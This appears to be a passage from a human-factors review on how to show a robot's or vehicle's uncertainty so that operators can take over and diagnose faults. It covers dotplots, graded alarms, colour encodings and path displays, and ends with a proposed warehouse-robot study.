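Time pressure can expose differences between formats that seem to work equally well without it. In wildfire experiments by Cheong and colleagues (2016), people used a map to decide whether to stay or leave. The format made little difference when they had time to think. Under time pressure, they did best with maps that showed risk in different hues, compared with text, simple boundary lines, shades of one colour or transparency. The University of Melbourne's *Red Alert*, which appears to describe the same experiments, gives the time limit as five seconds. That limit is closer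 to takeover conditions than anything else in this section, and the results are a reason to distrust a format tested only on people who had time to think.

A second task can interfere in a similar way. In *The Effect of cognitive load on decision making with graphically displayed uncertainty* (2014), Allen, Edwards and colleagues had people remember an eight-digit number while they read one of five kinds of graph. They could still pick out basic facts about the uncertainty, but they did worse when they had to reason about it. An operator who is steering, or trying to remember what the robot was doing, can probably still see that one carton has a lower figure than another, but working out what the figure implies about the fault is harder.

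Adding a number to an uncertainty symbol may not help. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, describes a target identification task in which people did worse when the symbol had written confidence values next to it. The review suggests that information overload may be the reason.

### Twenty dots at a bus stop

The best evidence that format matters comes from a study of bus passengers, in which Kay and colleagues compared several ways to draw the uncertainty in an arrival time, including a smooth curve and a new design called a quantile dotplot. To make a dotplot with 20 dots, the software divides the predicted distribution into 20 equally likely slices and draws a dot for each. A passenger who would accept missing one bus in ten can count two dots from the left and reach the stop before the time marked by the third.

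The same method works for the warehouse robot's position along the aisle. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.30 m, the dots go at

$$x_i=0.30\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{i-0.5}{20}\right)\text{ m},\qquad i=1,\dots,20$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Four of the 20 dots then lie more than 0.4 m from the estimated position. An operator can see from them that an error the width of a carton is unremarkable, without knowing what a standard deviation is.

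In Kay and colleagues' online experiment, 541 people saw a short tutorial before using each format, then estimated probabilities such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. For a true probability of 50%, the typical spread of their answers was 11 percentage points with 20 dots and 13 with the curve. With 100 dots, the answers were no more precise than with the curve. Kay and colleagues think this is because people can take in up to about five items at a glance but won't count a hundred. People were also more confident with 20 dots, though they found the curve more attractive. With 20 dots, their confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy, which wasn't true of the other formats.

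People can read a probability correctly and still decide badly, so Fernandes and colleagues tested decisions. Each of 408 people used one format to choose when to leave for the bus, 40 times. They earned coins for time at home or at brunch, lost coins while waiting at the stop, and saw the outcome after each choice. The coins became a cash bonus. The researchers compared the average payoff of each choice with the best possible.

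By the end, people who saw 50 dots were making choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points better than people who saw only a predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus did almost as well. Text did worse overall. Sentences based on a 60% or 99% chance came close to the graphs, but a sentence based on an 85% chance was hardly better than showing no uncertainty at all.

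### From the bus stop to the takeover

Most of the dots' benefit seems to have come with practice. People using the best formats improved their decisions by about 5 points over the 40 trials, while people without uncertainty information hardly improved. The final gap between the two groups was also about 5 points, so the dots probably gave little advantage at the start. In the pilot tests, performance levelled off after about 30 trials. An operator who first sees a dotplot during a takeover will probably gain little from it.

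The passengers also had no deadline, although the whole session took only ten minutes on average, or at most 15 seconds per decision. That is still several times longer than a driver's takeover time. A person taking over from a robot also has to work out which decision to make, whereas the passengers answered the same question 40 times.

More time pressure doesn't always lead to worse choices. In an earlier landing-site study that the helicopter researchers cite, people chose best under medium time pressure and worst under high. But none of these experiments interrupted people during another job and gave them three seconds. Some extra caution and the advantage of a format that people can read at a glance probably carry over to takeovers. The 5-point gain from the dots is much less likely to carry over, because it depended on repetition and quick feedback.

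A warehouse operator who handles 40 robot requests a day could learn a new probability format within a week, provided the software shows after each request whether the robot's figure was right. A driver who takes over twice a year will not get enough practice to learn it.

### "Possible" and "likely" failures

A graded alarm reduces a probability to a few levels. With two levels, the earlier alarm might divide its 209 warnings like this (the split is invented):

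| Signal | Picks that fail | Picks that succeed | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely failure" | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| "Possible failure" | 5 | 184 | 3% |
| No alarm | 7 | 784 | 1% |

An operator who answers only the "likely" alarms makes 20 checks and finds 8 failures. Answering the "possible" alarms too adds 189 checks and finds 5 more failures. At four seconds each, the extra checks take about 12.6 minutes. If catching a failure saves two minutes, those five save only ten, so ignoring the "possible" alarms is reasonable unless a failed pick could injure someone.

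People therefore still ignore warnings when they are graded, but grading can steer them towards ignoring the less important ones. This only works if the levels have clearly different failure rates. If both levels were right 6% of the time, the word "likely" would mislead operators, and they would probably learn to ignore it too.

The evidence on how people respond to confidence shown in levels is indirect. Hecht and colleagues cite work by Shani and colleagues on recommendation systems, in which people understood displays with few levels best and needed little or no training for them. In a second study, however, those displays slowed people down without making them significantly more accurate.

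Hecht and colleagues then redesigned their own symbol to resemble the signal bars on a phone, added a text label, and tested it with 32 drivers in a simulator. The drivers used a phone or tablet while the car drove, and sometimes the estimated time to the next takeover jumped by a few minutes. The symbol had no significant effect on trust, usability, acceptance or frustration. Twenty-one drivers preferred the display without it. Even among the 16 who had noticed the estimate jump both up and down, only three preferred the display with the symbol. The drivers may have had no use for the information, since the jumps were harmless and the car always gave 28 seconds' notice of a takeover.

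People can also miss a level change. Hecht and colleagues mention that some drivers in the commuting study by Large and colleagues never noticed the coloured reliability bar change, so they didn't adjust their behaviour. A sound for "likely failure" would avoid this, though it would make each false alarm more annoying.

Graded displays may increase caution as well. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* studied 81 people who lived near a volcano in New Zealand. Maps with zones from low to high hazard could make people perceive a greater threat and make more risk-averse decisions under pressure than maps that outlined each hazard separately. By analogy, an amber "possible failure" warning might lead operators to stop a robot that was working properly. None of these studies tested how people respond to graded alarms from a robot, so a designer would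 have to count needless stops as well as missed failures.

### What training and experience change

Training is the most effective way to prevent the simplest errors. The participants in the helicopter experiment read an explanation of where the slope errors came from and what the dots meant, and they used the dots sensibly. The five people in Hecht and colleagues' preliminary test were given no explanation, and most of them mistook confidence for time. A one-page briefing would probably prevent that mistake.

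General expertise seems to help less. In a threat identification task, expert air traffic operators were more confident than novices and looked up more detail about each target, but they were not significantly faster or more accurate. Statistics courses also made no significant difference to how students read two position discs on a map. The bus passengers improved by practicing the exact decision with the exact display. This suggests that operators should rehearse with recorded failures whose causes engineers already know. The training should include cases where a high figure was wrong, rather than just a warning about overconfidence, which can make people distrust good advice as well.

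### "Carton 0.62" in three seconds

An operator who glances at "carton 0.62" can see that the detector found something there and that the label is doubtful. If the other boxes show 0.90 or more, the operator can also see which one to check first. Allen and colleagues' participants could still do this kind of basic reading when they had a number to remember.

In three seconds, an operator can't safely infer more from the confidence figure than that the robot's label is doubtful. The figure doesn't show what else the object might be, whether the box is in the right place, or whether the doubtful label had anything to do with the robot stopping. The second decimal doesn't help, because the operator should read the carton's printed label whether the figure is 0.62 or 0.75. A cautious operator may also assume the low figure explains the failure and overlook a position error.

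A mark meaning "check this label" would work better than the number for the operator's first glance. The robot is standing still, so the operator usually has minutes to open the details, which could show "12 of 20 labels like this were right" and the second most likely label, tote.

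## Choosing a visual encoding

A display could signal "check this label" with a coloured outline around the carton, a flashing icon, a short sound or a vibration in the operator's chair. Each is an encoding, the visual, audible or tactile form a display uses to convey an uncertainty value. Researchers have compared many encodings, but most comparisons measured what people preferred, trusted or looked at. Only a few measured what people did when they had to take control.

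### One value or several

The simplest option is to show a single value for the whole robot. *Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023) adapts the health bar from video games, which shows how close a player is to losing. The bar shows the robot's "health", an estimate from 0 to 1 of how well it can do its job under the current conditions, and fades from green through amber to red as the value falls.

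Eight operators did one run with the bar and one without it. They supervised a simulated wheeled robot in arenas modelled on disaster sites, with obstacles, rough ground and noisy laser readings. They could let the robot drive itself between waypoints or take over with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to judge whether pairs of 3D objects on a second screen were the same.

The bar seems to have prompted operators to take over at sensible moments. While the robot's health was below 0.7, operators with the bar controlled it manually 65% of the time, compared with 45% without the bar. With the bar, the robot also spent less of the run below 0.7 (62% against 78%), but that difference isn't significant, and average completion times were almost identical. Accuracy on the object task was lower with the bar (90% against 95%), probably because operators had one more thing to look at.

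This was a pilot study with eight people and 13 significance tests. Each version of the interface also seems to have been tested in a different arena, so differences between the arenas could explain part of the effect.

Some operators had trouble reading the bar. One read the number as a countdown in seconds, much as drivers mistook an unlabelled confidence bar for time remaining. Another didn't know what to do when the bar turned amber, and three thought the colours sometimes didn't match the robot's condition. Novices relied more on the colours, while people with experience of robots wanted more of the information behind the colours.

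An operator with a joystick can help a struggling robot without knowing whether rough ground or laser noise caused the trouble. The warehouse operator needs to know which fault occurred, and any of the three faults could turn the same bar amber. A single value would be more useful on an overview screen for several robots.

The robot's own screen could show separate readings for perception and policy uncertainty. Drivers in Kunze's study took over about equally well with one icon or two, but they didn't have to choose between remedies, as the warehouse operator does.

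### Numbers, colours and shapes

A designer must also decide whether to show each reading as a number, one of a few levels or a graphic. People seem able to use any of these. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Finger and Bisantz in which graphics supported decisions as well as words or numbers did. It also cites a study by Noah and colleagues in which people matched lane-keeping displays to the intended reliability levels with similar accuracy across display types.

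The designer can therefore choose by other criteria. A number is suitable only if it is well calibrated, and it takes an operator time to read. A change of colour is quicker to notice but shows less detail.

Kunze and colleagues tested which graphical changes people understand most readily. They showed 46 licensed drivers still pictures of a road on a monitor, overlaid with shapes representing the car's uncertainty. About half the drivers saw shapes for steering, and the rest saw shapes for braking and accelerating. The researchers varied 11 visual properties, such as colour, size, blur and flashing rate, each at three levels.

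The drivers sorted the three levels of each property by urgency. Their score was the share of the three pairs that they put in the expected order. Someone who ordered the levels as low, high, medium would get two pairs right and score 0.67. Random sorting would average 0.5. The drivers then rated how suitable each property was, from 0 to 100. The table gives the four highest-rated properties.

| Property | Sorting score, steering | Sorting score, speed | Rating, steering | Rating, speed |
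|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (blue, purple, red) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 83 | 79 |
| Transparency | 0.91 | 0.87 | 68 | 59 |
| Flashing rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 66 | 59 |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 65 | 58 |

Hue did best overall, and Kunze and colleagues recommend it along with animation. Drivers hardly agreed on some other properties. For the speed display, coarser or finer texture scored 0.52, about what guessing would give.

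Edge sharpness, size, lightness and saturation worked in the opposite direction from earlier research on maps. In that research, a blurred edge suggested more uncertainty, but the drivers tended to treat the sharper version as more urgent, with only weak agreement. Kunze and colleagues explain that an uncertain area on a map is vague information, whereas an uncertain car is a reason to pay attention.

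A robot's display needs to show both that an estimate is imprecise and that something needs the operator's attention. On the map, a fuzzy region around the robot can show that its position is uncertain. On the camera picture, a blurred or washed-out outline around a carton the robot is unsure about might look like something the operator can ignore, so a bright amber dashed outline would be safer. The operator should also be able to read the warning without the colour, because some people can't tell red from green.

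In the sorting task, the researchers asked about urgency because people in pilot tests had struggled with the terms "uncertainty" and "reliability". The results therefore show that people read red as urgent, but not that they would read it as "the detector may be wrong". The study also involved no driving or takeovers, and the drivers saw all three levels side by side, whereas someone taking over would see only one.

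People may not want a symbol even if it is familiar and easy to read. Most of the 32 drivers who tried Hecht and colleagues' signal-bar symbol preferred not to have it.

### On a panel, over the scene or at the edge of vision

The heartbeat display was in the instrument cluster, so drivers had to look away from the road to check it. Projecting it onto the windscreen may not solve this. Kunze and colleagues cite evidence that drivers attend to projected content instead of the road and do worse at their task, even though they rate the projection higher than a display lower down. This is also a reason to be wary of choosing an encoding by preference alone.

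Placing information on the object it describes can avoid some of the switching. In a military experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, people relied on an automated target identifier more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the target's identity instead of showing it separately. Written confidence values beside a symbol made people do worse in a task described in the Australian review, so it may be better to change the symbol itself than to add text.

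The software can draw uncertainty directly on a remote operator's camera picture, so the operator needs no special windscreen. A coloured outline on a carton shows which carton is in doubt, unlike the word "perception" in amber on a side panel.

Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, compared displays for drivers who watch videos while the car drives. Their 215 participants took a simulated drive of about 14 minutes, with short documentaries projected over the road. One group saw only the videos. Another also saw wing-shaped bars beside the video, which grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, a message to check the environment replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. The last group had both the bars and the interruptions.

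The uncertainty came from the combined ratings of eighteen specialists, not from a machine. They had watched the drive and turned a mouse wheel to rate how complex or unstable each moment was.

| Display | Average time looking at the video area | The same, excluding periods of high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
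| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not significantly change how long people looked at the video, though the data are compatible with anything from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. Interruptions reduced viewing time by 97 seconds, 78 of them while the video was playing normally. People kept looking up from the video between interruptions, perhaps because each interruption reminded them of their job.

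Gerber and colleagues recommend combining the interruptions with the bars, which could give people advance notice. In their heat maps of where people looked, the combined group seemed quicker to turn to the road than the group with interruptions alone, but the difference in viewing time between the two groups was only 22 seconds and not significant. Their impression that the group with only the bars reacted late to a pedestrian also comes from the heat maps, without a statistical test.

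The bars' failure is surprising after the heartbeat experiment. One difference is that the heartbeat stayed at its maximum for 40 seconds, while Gerber's bars moved up and down through ordinary city traffic. The video was also partly transparent and overlaid the road, so the eye tracker couldn't distinguish watching the video from looking through it.

Usability scores were similar in all four groups, around 56 out of 100, and people remembered the videos about equally well. The interruptions therefore seem to have done little harm. However, the study didn't measure takeovers, and the drivers were no better at spotting the special roadside signs they had to look for. More time looking at the road is a plausible sign of readiness, but it doesn't show that takeovers would be safer.

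If an operator does paperwork between robot requests, the interface could cover the paperwork window when a robot is likely to need help. This would get the operator's attention, but the robot's own screen would still have to show the fault.

Kunze's later display used the strip of light and vibrating seat to convey uncertainty outside the centre of vision. In a simulator, drivers glanced at it less than at the heartbeat panel and reported less effort, while the benefits for driving performance and trust remained. This is one of the few comparisons of encodings that measured driving performance as well as opinions.

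The light and the vibration changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Peripheral vision is also poor at detail, so a strip along the edge of a monitor could get an operator to look at a robot, but it couldn't mark the carton with the glare on its tape.

### Sound and vibration

An operator can hear a sound or feel a vibration without looking at anything. In *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023), 34 people used a virtual-reality driving simulator that conveyed the car's confidence visually, by sound or by vibration, and also drove without any confidence information. Sound and vibration improved their ratings of user experience, trust and perceived safety. With confidence information, they also engaged less in a second task in critical situations, which suggests that the information got their attention.

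The ratings don't show whether people took over better. Greater trust is also an odd measure of success for a warning, since a driver who hears that the automation is struggling should perhaps trust it less at that moment. Greater trust could still be a good sign if people trusted the car to warn them rather than to drive perfectly.

False alarms limit how often a designer can use sound. The two-version policy alarm described earlier would sound during about one in five successful picks, which few operators would tolerate for a whole shift. An operator who watches several robots would also have to work out which one sounded the alarm. A short sound when a robot stops would get the operator's attention, and a mark on the screen would then show the location.

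Vibration also conveys location poorly, at least when it is delivered through a chair. A hand controller can convey more because the operator feels the force on the movement it refers to. SPIRIT's guidance force worked this way, but the study didn't separately test how useful the force was as a cue.

### Drawing where the machine will go

Operators can compare a predicted path with the scene, which they can't do with a confidence figure. But the prediction is itself uncertain, and designers have tried to show this with colours, fading and widening shapes.

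*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 such designs online. Each of 280 people watched a two-minute simulated ride through a city. Each vehicle's predicted path appeared as a single line, a pair of lines or a widening cone. Depending on the version, the path turned from blue to red with distance, faded out, did both or did neither. One further group saw no paths.

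No design was clearly best, and none differed significantly from showing no paths on trust, perceived safety or mental workload. Fading made the display somewhat harder to understand. People who saw a single line rated their understanding of the situation higher than those who saw a pair of lines, which one viewer said looked like headlights.

In their abstract, Colley and colleagues call colour the best way to convey uncertainty, but they chose the coloured line partly because earlier studies had used it. Their data are stronger evidence against fading than for colour.

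In a second study, 238 other people watched nearly seven minutes of real driving with predictions from a working neural network. Each person saw the car's planned path, other vehicles' predicted paths, both, or neither. All paths used the blue-to-red colours. Trust averaged 3.71 on a five-point scale with the planned path and 3.41 without it. Differences in perceived safety weren't significant, although the abstract reports an improvement.

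People who saw other vehicles' predicted paths also thought the car steered and braked better. Steering scored 6.03 out of 7 with those paths alone, compared with 5.14 with no paths. But everyone watched the same drive, filmed with a person driving, so the drawings improved people's opinion of driving that the software hadn't done. A display that makes the machine look more capable could do harm when an operator is deciding whether to intervene.

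The display also left out much of the uncertainty. The network produced six possible paths for each vehicle and a probability for each path, but to reduce clutter the screen showed only the most likely one. If a robot assigns a 45% probability to reaching for the left carton and 40% to reaching for the right one, a single coloured line towards the left carton would hide the alternative that the operator most needs to see.

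*Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) measured performance as well as opinions when 24 novices drove a simulated robot over lunar terrain to a target. The novices saw the effect of each command after 2.56 seconds, the minimum round-trip delay between the Earth and the Moon. They drove remotely throughout rather than taking over partway, but someone who takes over a distant robot may face a similar delay.

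Each participant tried four displays in varying order. The first showed only the delayed video. The second added moving blocks that showed when each key press would take effect. The third showed the path the robot should follow, with a line for each wheel and one for the centre. The fourth showed the centre line inside a shaded region whose edges marked the worst deviation that bumps, slipping wheels and uneven motors could cause.

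The region widens because small differences between the wheels add up. For a robot with wheels a distance $d$ apart, turning at speeds $v_L$ and $v_R$, the forward speed and turning rate are

$$v=\frac{v_L+v_R}{2},\qquad \omega=\frac{v_R-v_L}{d}$$

Suppose the wheels are 0.30 m apart, both should run at 0.25 m/s, and each may be up to 5% fast or slow. In the worst case one is 5% fast and the other 5% slow, so the robot turns at 0.083 radians per second, or nearly 5° per second. If it should be going straight, its sideways error after $t$ seconds is roughly

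$$e(t)\approx\tfrac12\,v\,\omega\,t^2$$

This is 1 cm after one second and 7 cm after 2.56 seconds. The region marks an outer limit and does not show probability. If the wheel errors keep changing direction, the robot will usually end up much nearer the centre line.

| Measure | Video only | Command timing | Path | Path with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean completion time | 199 s | 204 s | 138 s | 185 s |
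| Runs unfinished after 300 s | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pauses of at least 2.56 s, mean | 7.8 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Mental demand (0 to 20) | 13.2 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 9.3 |

People finished significantly faster with the plain path than with any other display, and they could keep driving instead of stopping after each command to see what had happened. The path with bounds lowered mental demand compared with the video alone, but it did not significantly reduce completion time or the number of pauses.

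Participants' comments help explain this. One used the shaded region to see whether the robot might hit a rock. Another found it hard to steer by and instead watched a single point in the middle. Cardinaels and colleagues conclude that the bounds showed people the uncertainty but didn't make clear how to act on it.

This may underrate the bounds. The terrain kept the robot from straying far off the route, and the researchers measured speed, not accuracy. If a driver avoided a dangerous gap because the shaded region touched its edge, this task would not count that as a benefit. Only the plain path showed where each wheel would go, so the two displays also differed in more than the bounds.

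The result suggests showing the warehouse operator different things before and after the takeover. An operator looking for the fault may learn something from several possible movements spread across the picture. Once the operator is steering the arm, a single line showing where the current command will take it is probably easier to use.

### A robot that hesitates

Many robot arms have no screen, but they can show low confidence by moving slowly, pausing or pulling back. Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues tested this in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), using a pill-packing task with a real arm and 36 people. In the scenario, a factory mishap might have spoiled some of the pills. The robot picked up suspect boxes and conveyed how confident it was that they were defective. The person then decided whether to ship the package or send it for more testing.

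One group saw the robot's confidence on a screen as an icon array, in which the share of marked symbols gives the probability, while the other group saw the arm hesitate to convey it. Both groups saw low, high and 100% confidence. The encoding affected how people reached their decisions and how transparent they found the robot at each confidence level. The task resembles the warehouse operator's first check because both involve judging a doubtful item, but nobody took control of the robot.

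Hesitation would be a risky signal in the warehouse. An arm may start and stop unintentionally when its policy is uncertain about how to grip padded wrap. If the designer also programmed deliberate hesitation, the operator couldn't tell the signal from the fault. People standing beside the robot might benefit more, because they can see where the arm is pointing and have no screen to look at. A remote operator who opens the camera feed after the arm has stopped would miss the movement.

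### Encodings for the warehouse robot

The three faults need different marks because they lie in different places. For the glare, a dashed amber outline can show the candidate carton that fell below the detector's threshold. Its label should read "possible carton", so the operator knows the robot didn't accept it. If the detector has no candidate, the software can mark the shelf location given in the order and label it "no carton found".

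The position error is easier to see if the software draws the edges of the racks from its map over the live camera picture. If the robot's position estimate is off by 0.4 m along the aisle, every drawn upright is shifted by that distance from the real one. One carton in an unexpected place could mean someone put it on the wrong shelf, but a shift of the whole rack suggests that the position estimate is wrong. The drawing shows this even if the robot hasn't detected the error. Like the laser-scan check, it needs an upright or another landmark in view. A position ellipse on the map can supplement it.

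The padded wrap should produce a mark at the gripper, such as "grip uncertain" in amber beside the planned movement. The mark appears only if the policy's uncertainty estimate rises, so a policy that is confidently wrong would trigger no warning. The display therefore shouldn't show a green "grip OK" at other times, because green would suggest a certainty that the estimates can't support.

Two marks may also appear at once, for example if the wrap makes the detector uncertain as well. The operator should then check both places. The table lists these proposals with the closest evidence for each.

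| Fault | Encoding | Where it points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare hides the carton from the detector | Broken amber outline labelled "possible carton", or "no carton found" at the shelf location | The carton and the detector | Kunze and colleagues found that people sort and rate hue well, and cite better reliance when a display combines reliability with the target. In Wang and colleagues' study, boxes around detected objects did not significantly improve takeovers from silent failures. |
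| Position is wrong by 0.4 m | Rack edges from the map over the camera picture, with a labelled ellipse and the time of the last scan match | The robot's position on the map | Students in Hegarty and colleagues' experiments read position discs fairly sensibly with no time limit. The drawn rack edges have no operator test behind them. |
| Policy has never met padded wrap | "Grip uncertain" in amber at the gripper, with the planned movement; a single predicted path once the operator steers | The grasp and the policy | Cardinaels and colleagues found that a predicted path speeds up remote driving. They did not test arms or diagnosis. Kunze's separate icons for steering and speed made no significant overall difference to takeovers. |

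## Testing whether the display helps operators find the fault

A designer who has added these marks to the warehouse display still needs to know whether they make operators more likely to find the right fault. Most of the experiments described so far can't answer this, because the researchers measured how quickly and safely people took over or how they felt about it.

### What the usual measures miss

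Takeover time ends at the first deliberate input, whether or not it is correct. An operator who outlines the carton after four seconds scores well on this measure even if the real problem is the robot's position. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) add in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* that a driver can take over quickly by braking hard, which endangers the vehicles behind.

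Trust is no better as a measure of diagnosis. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot and chose between betting on the robot and betting on a coin toss, with $2 of their pay at stake. Once the robot succeeded after a failure, they treated it as reliable again, whatever the type of failure. Workload is ambiguous too, because it falls both when a display makes the fault obvious and when operators stop checking.

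### Three better measures

The main measure should be the share of faults for which the operator correctly names the part that failed. If the operator chooses from perception, position and policy, guessing gives 33%. Assuming operators guess evenly when they don't know, a score of 50% would mean they knew the answer in only 25% of cases, and a score of 70% would mean they knew it in 55%. A "can't tell" option reduces guessing. Researchers can also ask operators how sure they are, as in *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), because an operator who is wrong but certain won't ask a colleague.

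The time to identify a fault starts at the takeover request and ends when the operator commits to an answer. Averaging this time over correct answers alone can mislead. Suppose five of ten operators find the fault without a display, each in 20 seconds. With the display, those five take 15 seconds each, and three others find the fault in 45 seconds each. The average rises from 20 to 26 seconds, although the display helped all eight. The share of all operators who have found the fault by 15, 30 and 60 seconds is a better measure to report.

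The third measure is whether the operator's first action suits the fault. Researchers should score each fault separately, because an operator who always outlines the carton first would take the right first action for every glare fault without diagnosing anything.

### Experiments that scored the diagnosis

Process-control researchers have used similar measures. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in which a valve might leak or a sensor might break. An alarm signaled each fault, and the students had to order the right repair. A decision aid also identified the fault for 42 of them, while the other 14 had to work it out from the gauges.

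When the aid was right, the students' first repair order was correct almost every time, compared with 91% without the aid. When the aid later gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, although the gauges contradicted it. Without the aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every gauge they needed, but they had spent less time on each than the students who caught the error.

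These results give a rough idea of how accurate such an aid has to be. At most 57% of the students with the aid were right when it was wrong. If $q$ is the share of faults that the aid diagnoses correctly, it improves on the 91% only when

$$100q+57(1-q)>91,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad q>0.79$$

The 57% comes from a single fault, and people might check more carefully if the aid were often wrong. But the calculation shows that an aid that is right about three faults out of four could leave operators worse off.

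Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found a similar pattern in another process-control simulation. A correct aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate. When it first failed, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Missing advice can still lead to many errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which people with a computer aid responded wrongly to about 41% of events when it failed to prompt them, while people without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. With false prompts, the error rate was 65%. Operators could similarly miss a fault when a warehouse display that usually marks it marks nothing.

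In the closest robot study, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 non-experts simulated failures of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, and asked for the cause and a solution each time. Everyone first saw six failures without explanations. For the next twelve, some people still got no explanation, some got only the failed action ("Robot could not find the object"), and others also got the reason, such as the object being hidden from view. Some explanations also included the last step the robot had completed.

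People identified the cause better when the explanation included a reason than when they got no explanation (p = 0.001) or were told only which action failed (p = 0.014). They also found better solutions than people who got no explanation (p = 0.007). Explanations that gave both the reason and the last completed step helped even with internal failures that weren't visible in the pictures, such as the warehouse robot's position error.

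Those explanations were always right, because the researchers wrote them. In a second study, with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations, and they worked about as well. But Das and colleagues had picked the best of ten trained networks using the same 12 simulations they then showed participants, so the network might get more explanations wrong on new failures.

None of these aids displayed a confidence level. McGuirl and Sarter showed pilots a confidence figure, but they measured stalls and reversed responses and did not test whether the pilots could say where the ice was. It therefore remains largely untested whether showing operators a robot's uncertainty helps them name the failed part.

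### Freezing the screen and asking

In a freeze-and-ask test, researchers stop the simulation without warning and ask people about the situation. In the heartbeat study, the freeze came before anything had failed. To test diagnosis, researchers have to freeze the simulation after the fault and ask about the robot, for example which part failed and where the robot really is.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues investigated why people follow a wrong diagnosis. They froze the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected the aid's diagnosis, then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked and how those readings related to each other. By comparing the answers with the mouse clicks, they could identify students who hadn't opened the contradicting reading, students who had opened it but couldn't report it, and students who reported it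 but followed the aid anyway. Their results suggest that all three happen. Each would need a different remedy, since making a reading easier to open doesn't help someone who looks at it without taking it in.

Freezing the task to question operators has limits. They may forget something they understood a moment earlier, or work out the answer only when they hear the question. After the first freeze, they know what they will be asked next and may prepare for it. An early freeze comes before they have had time to diagnose the fault, while a late one doesn't show how quickly they diagnosed it. Stopping the task also prevents researchers from seeing what the operator would have done next. It therefore makes sense to freeze only once, at the end of the session, and to rely on the operator's actions as evidence before that.

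### A study of the warehouse robot

The researchers would first record failures of the real robot and confirm the cause of each. They would then randomly assign operators to four groups, all with the same camera picture, map and takeover chime. Every group would hear the same chime because the benefit in the heartbeat study could have come from an early prompt to look up.

| Group | Extra information | What the comparison tests |
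|---|---|---|
| No display | None | Baseline for the other groups |
| Ideal signal | Uncertainty marks that always point to the failed part | Against no display: whether operators can use the marks at all |
| Real signal | The same marks, driven by the robot's recorded estimates | Against the ideal signal: how much the estimates' errors cost |
| Plain message | A sentence such as "Check the robot's position", based on the same recorded estimates | Against the real signal: whether the marks work better than a sentence |

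The researchers have to script the ideal signal, which always points to the faulty part, because no robot produces one. If the ideal signal doesn't help operators find the fault, better uncertainty estimates won't make the display useful. The plain message has to be wrong whenever the real signal points to the wrong part. Otherwise the message could do better in the comparison just because it is more accurate.

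Each operator would handle 60 requests. Most would be routine, such as confirming a label, but six would involve real faults. In half of those, the real signal would mislead the operator or show nothing.

| Fault | What the real signal shows | Suitable first action |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | Dashed outline around the carton | Outline the carton |
| Glare | "Grip uncertain", with no mark on the carton | Outline the carton |
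| Position off by 0.4 m | Large ellipse and an old scan match | Correct the position |
| Position off by 0.4 m | Small ellipse and a recent scan match | Correct the position |
| Padded wrap | "Grip uncertain" | Pick by hand |
| Padded wrap | Nothing | Pick by hand |

In the fourth and sixth rows, the robot reports high confidence but is wrong. A few routine requests should also flag a problem that doesn't exist, to test whether operators "correct" something that was fine. For example, dragging a correctly placed robot across the map would create a new position error.

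Operators would practise on other recorded faults and learn that the marks can be wrong, but not how many faults to expect. In the test, they would act on each request and then choose a cause from a list, as they might in an ordinary incident report. They would get no feedback until the end. To keep anyone from anticipating the final failure, Manzey and colleagues also told students in their second experiment to expect five blocks of work, although some did only one.

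The results should be reported separately for faults where the real signal was right and faults where it wasn't. If operators find 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second, they find 55% overall in this test, where the two kinds are equally common. In a warehouse where the signal is right for nine faults out of ten, they would find 75%.

The participants should be working operators or people with equivalent training. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid significantly improved detection by novices (p = 0.003) but not by certified screeners (p = 0.68). A test on students might therefore overstate how much the display helps experienced operators.

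### How many operators the study needs

Suppose 50% of operators identify the fault without the display, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70%. With $p_1=0.5$, $p_2=0.7$ and an average $\bar p=0.6$, the number of people per group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx93$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Four groups would need 372 people if each person gave one answer.

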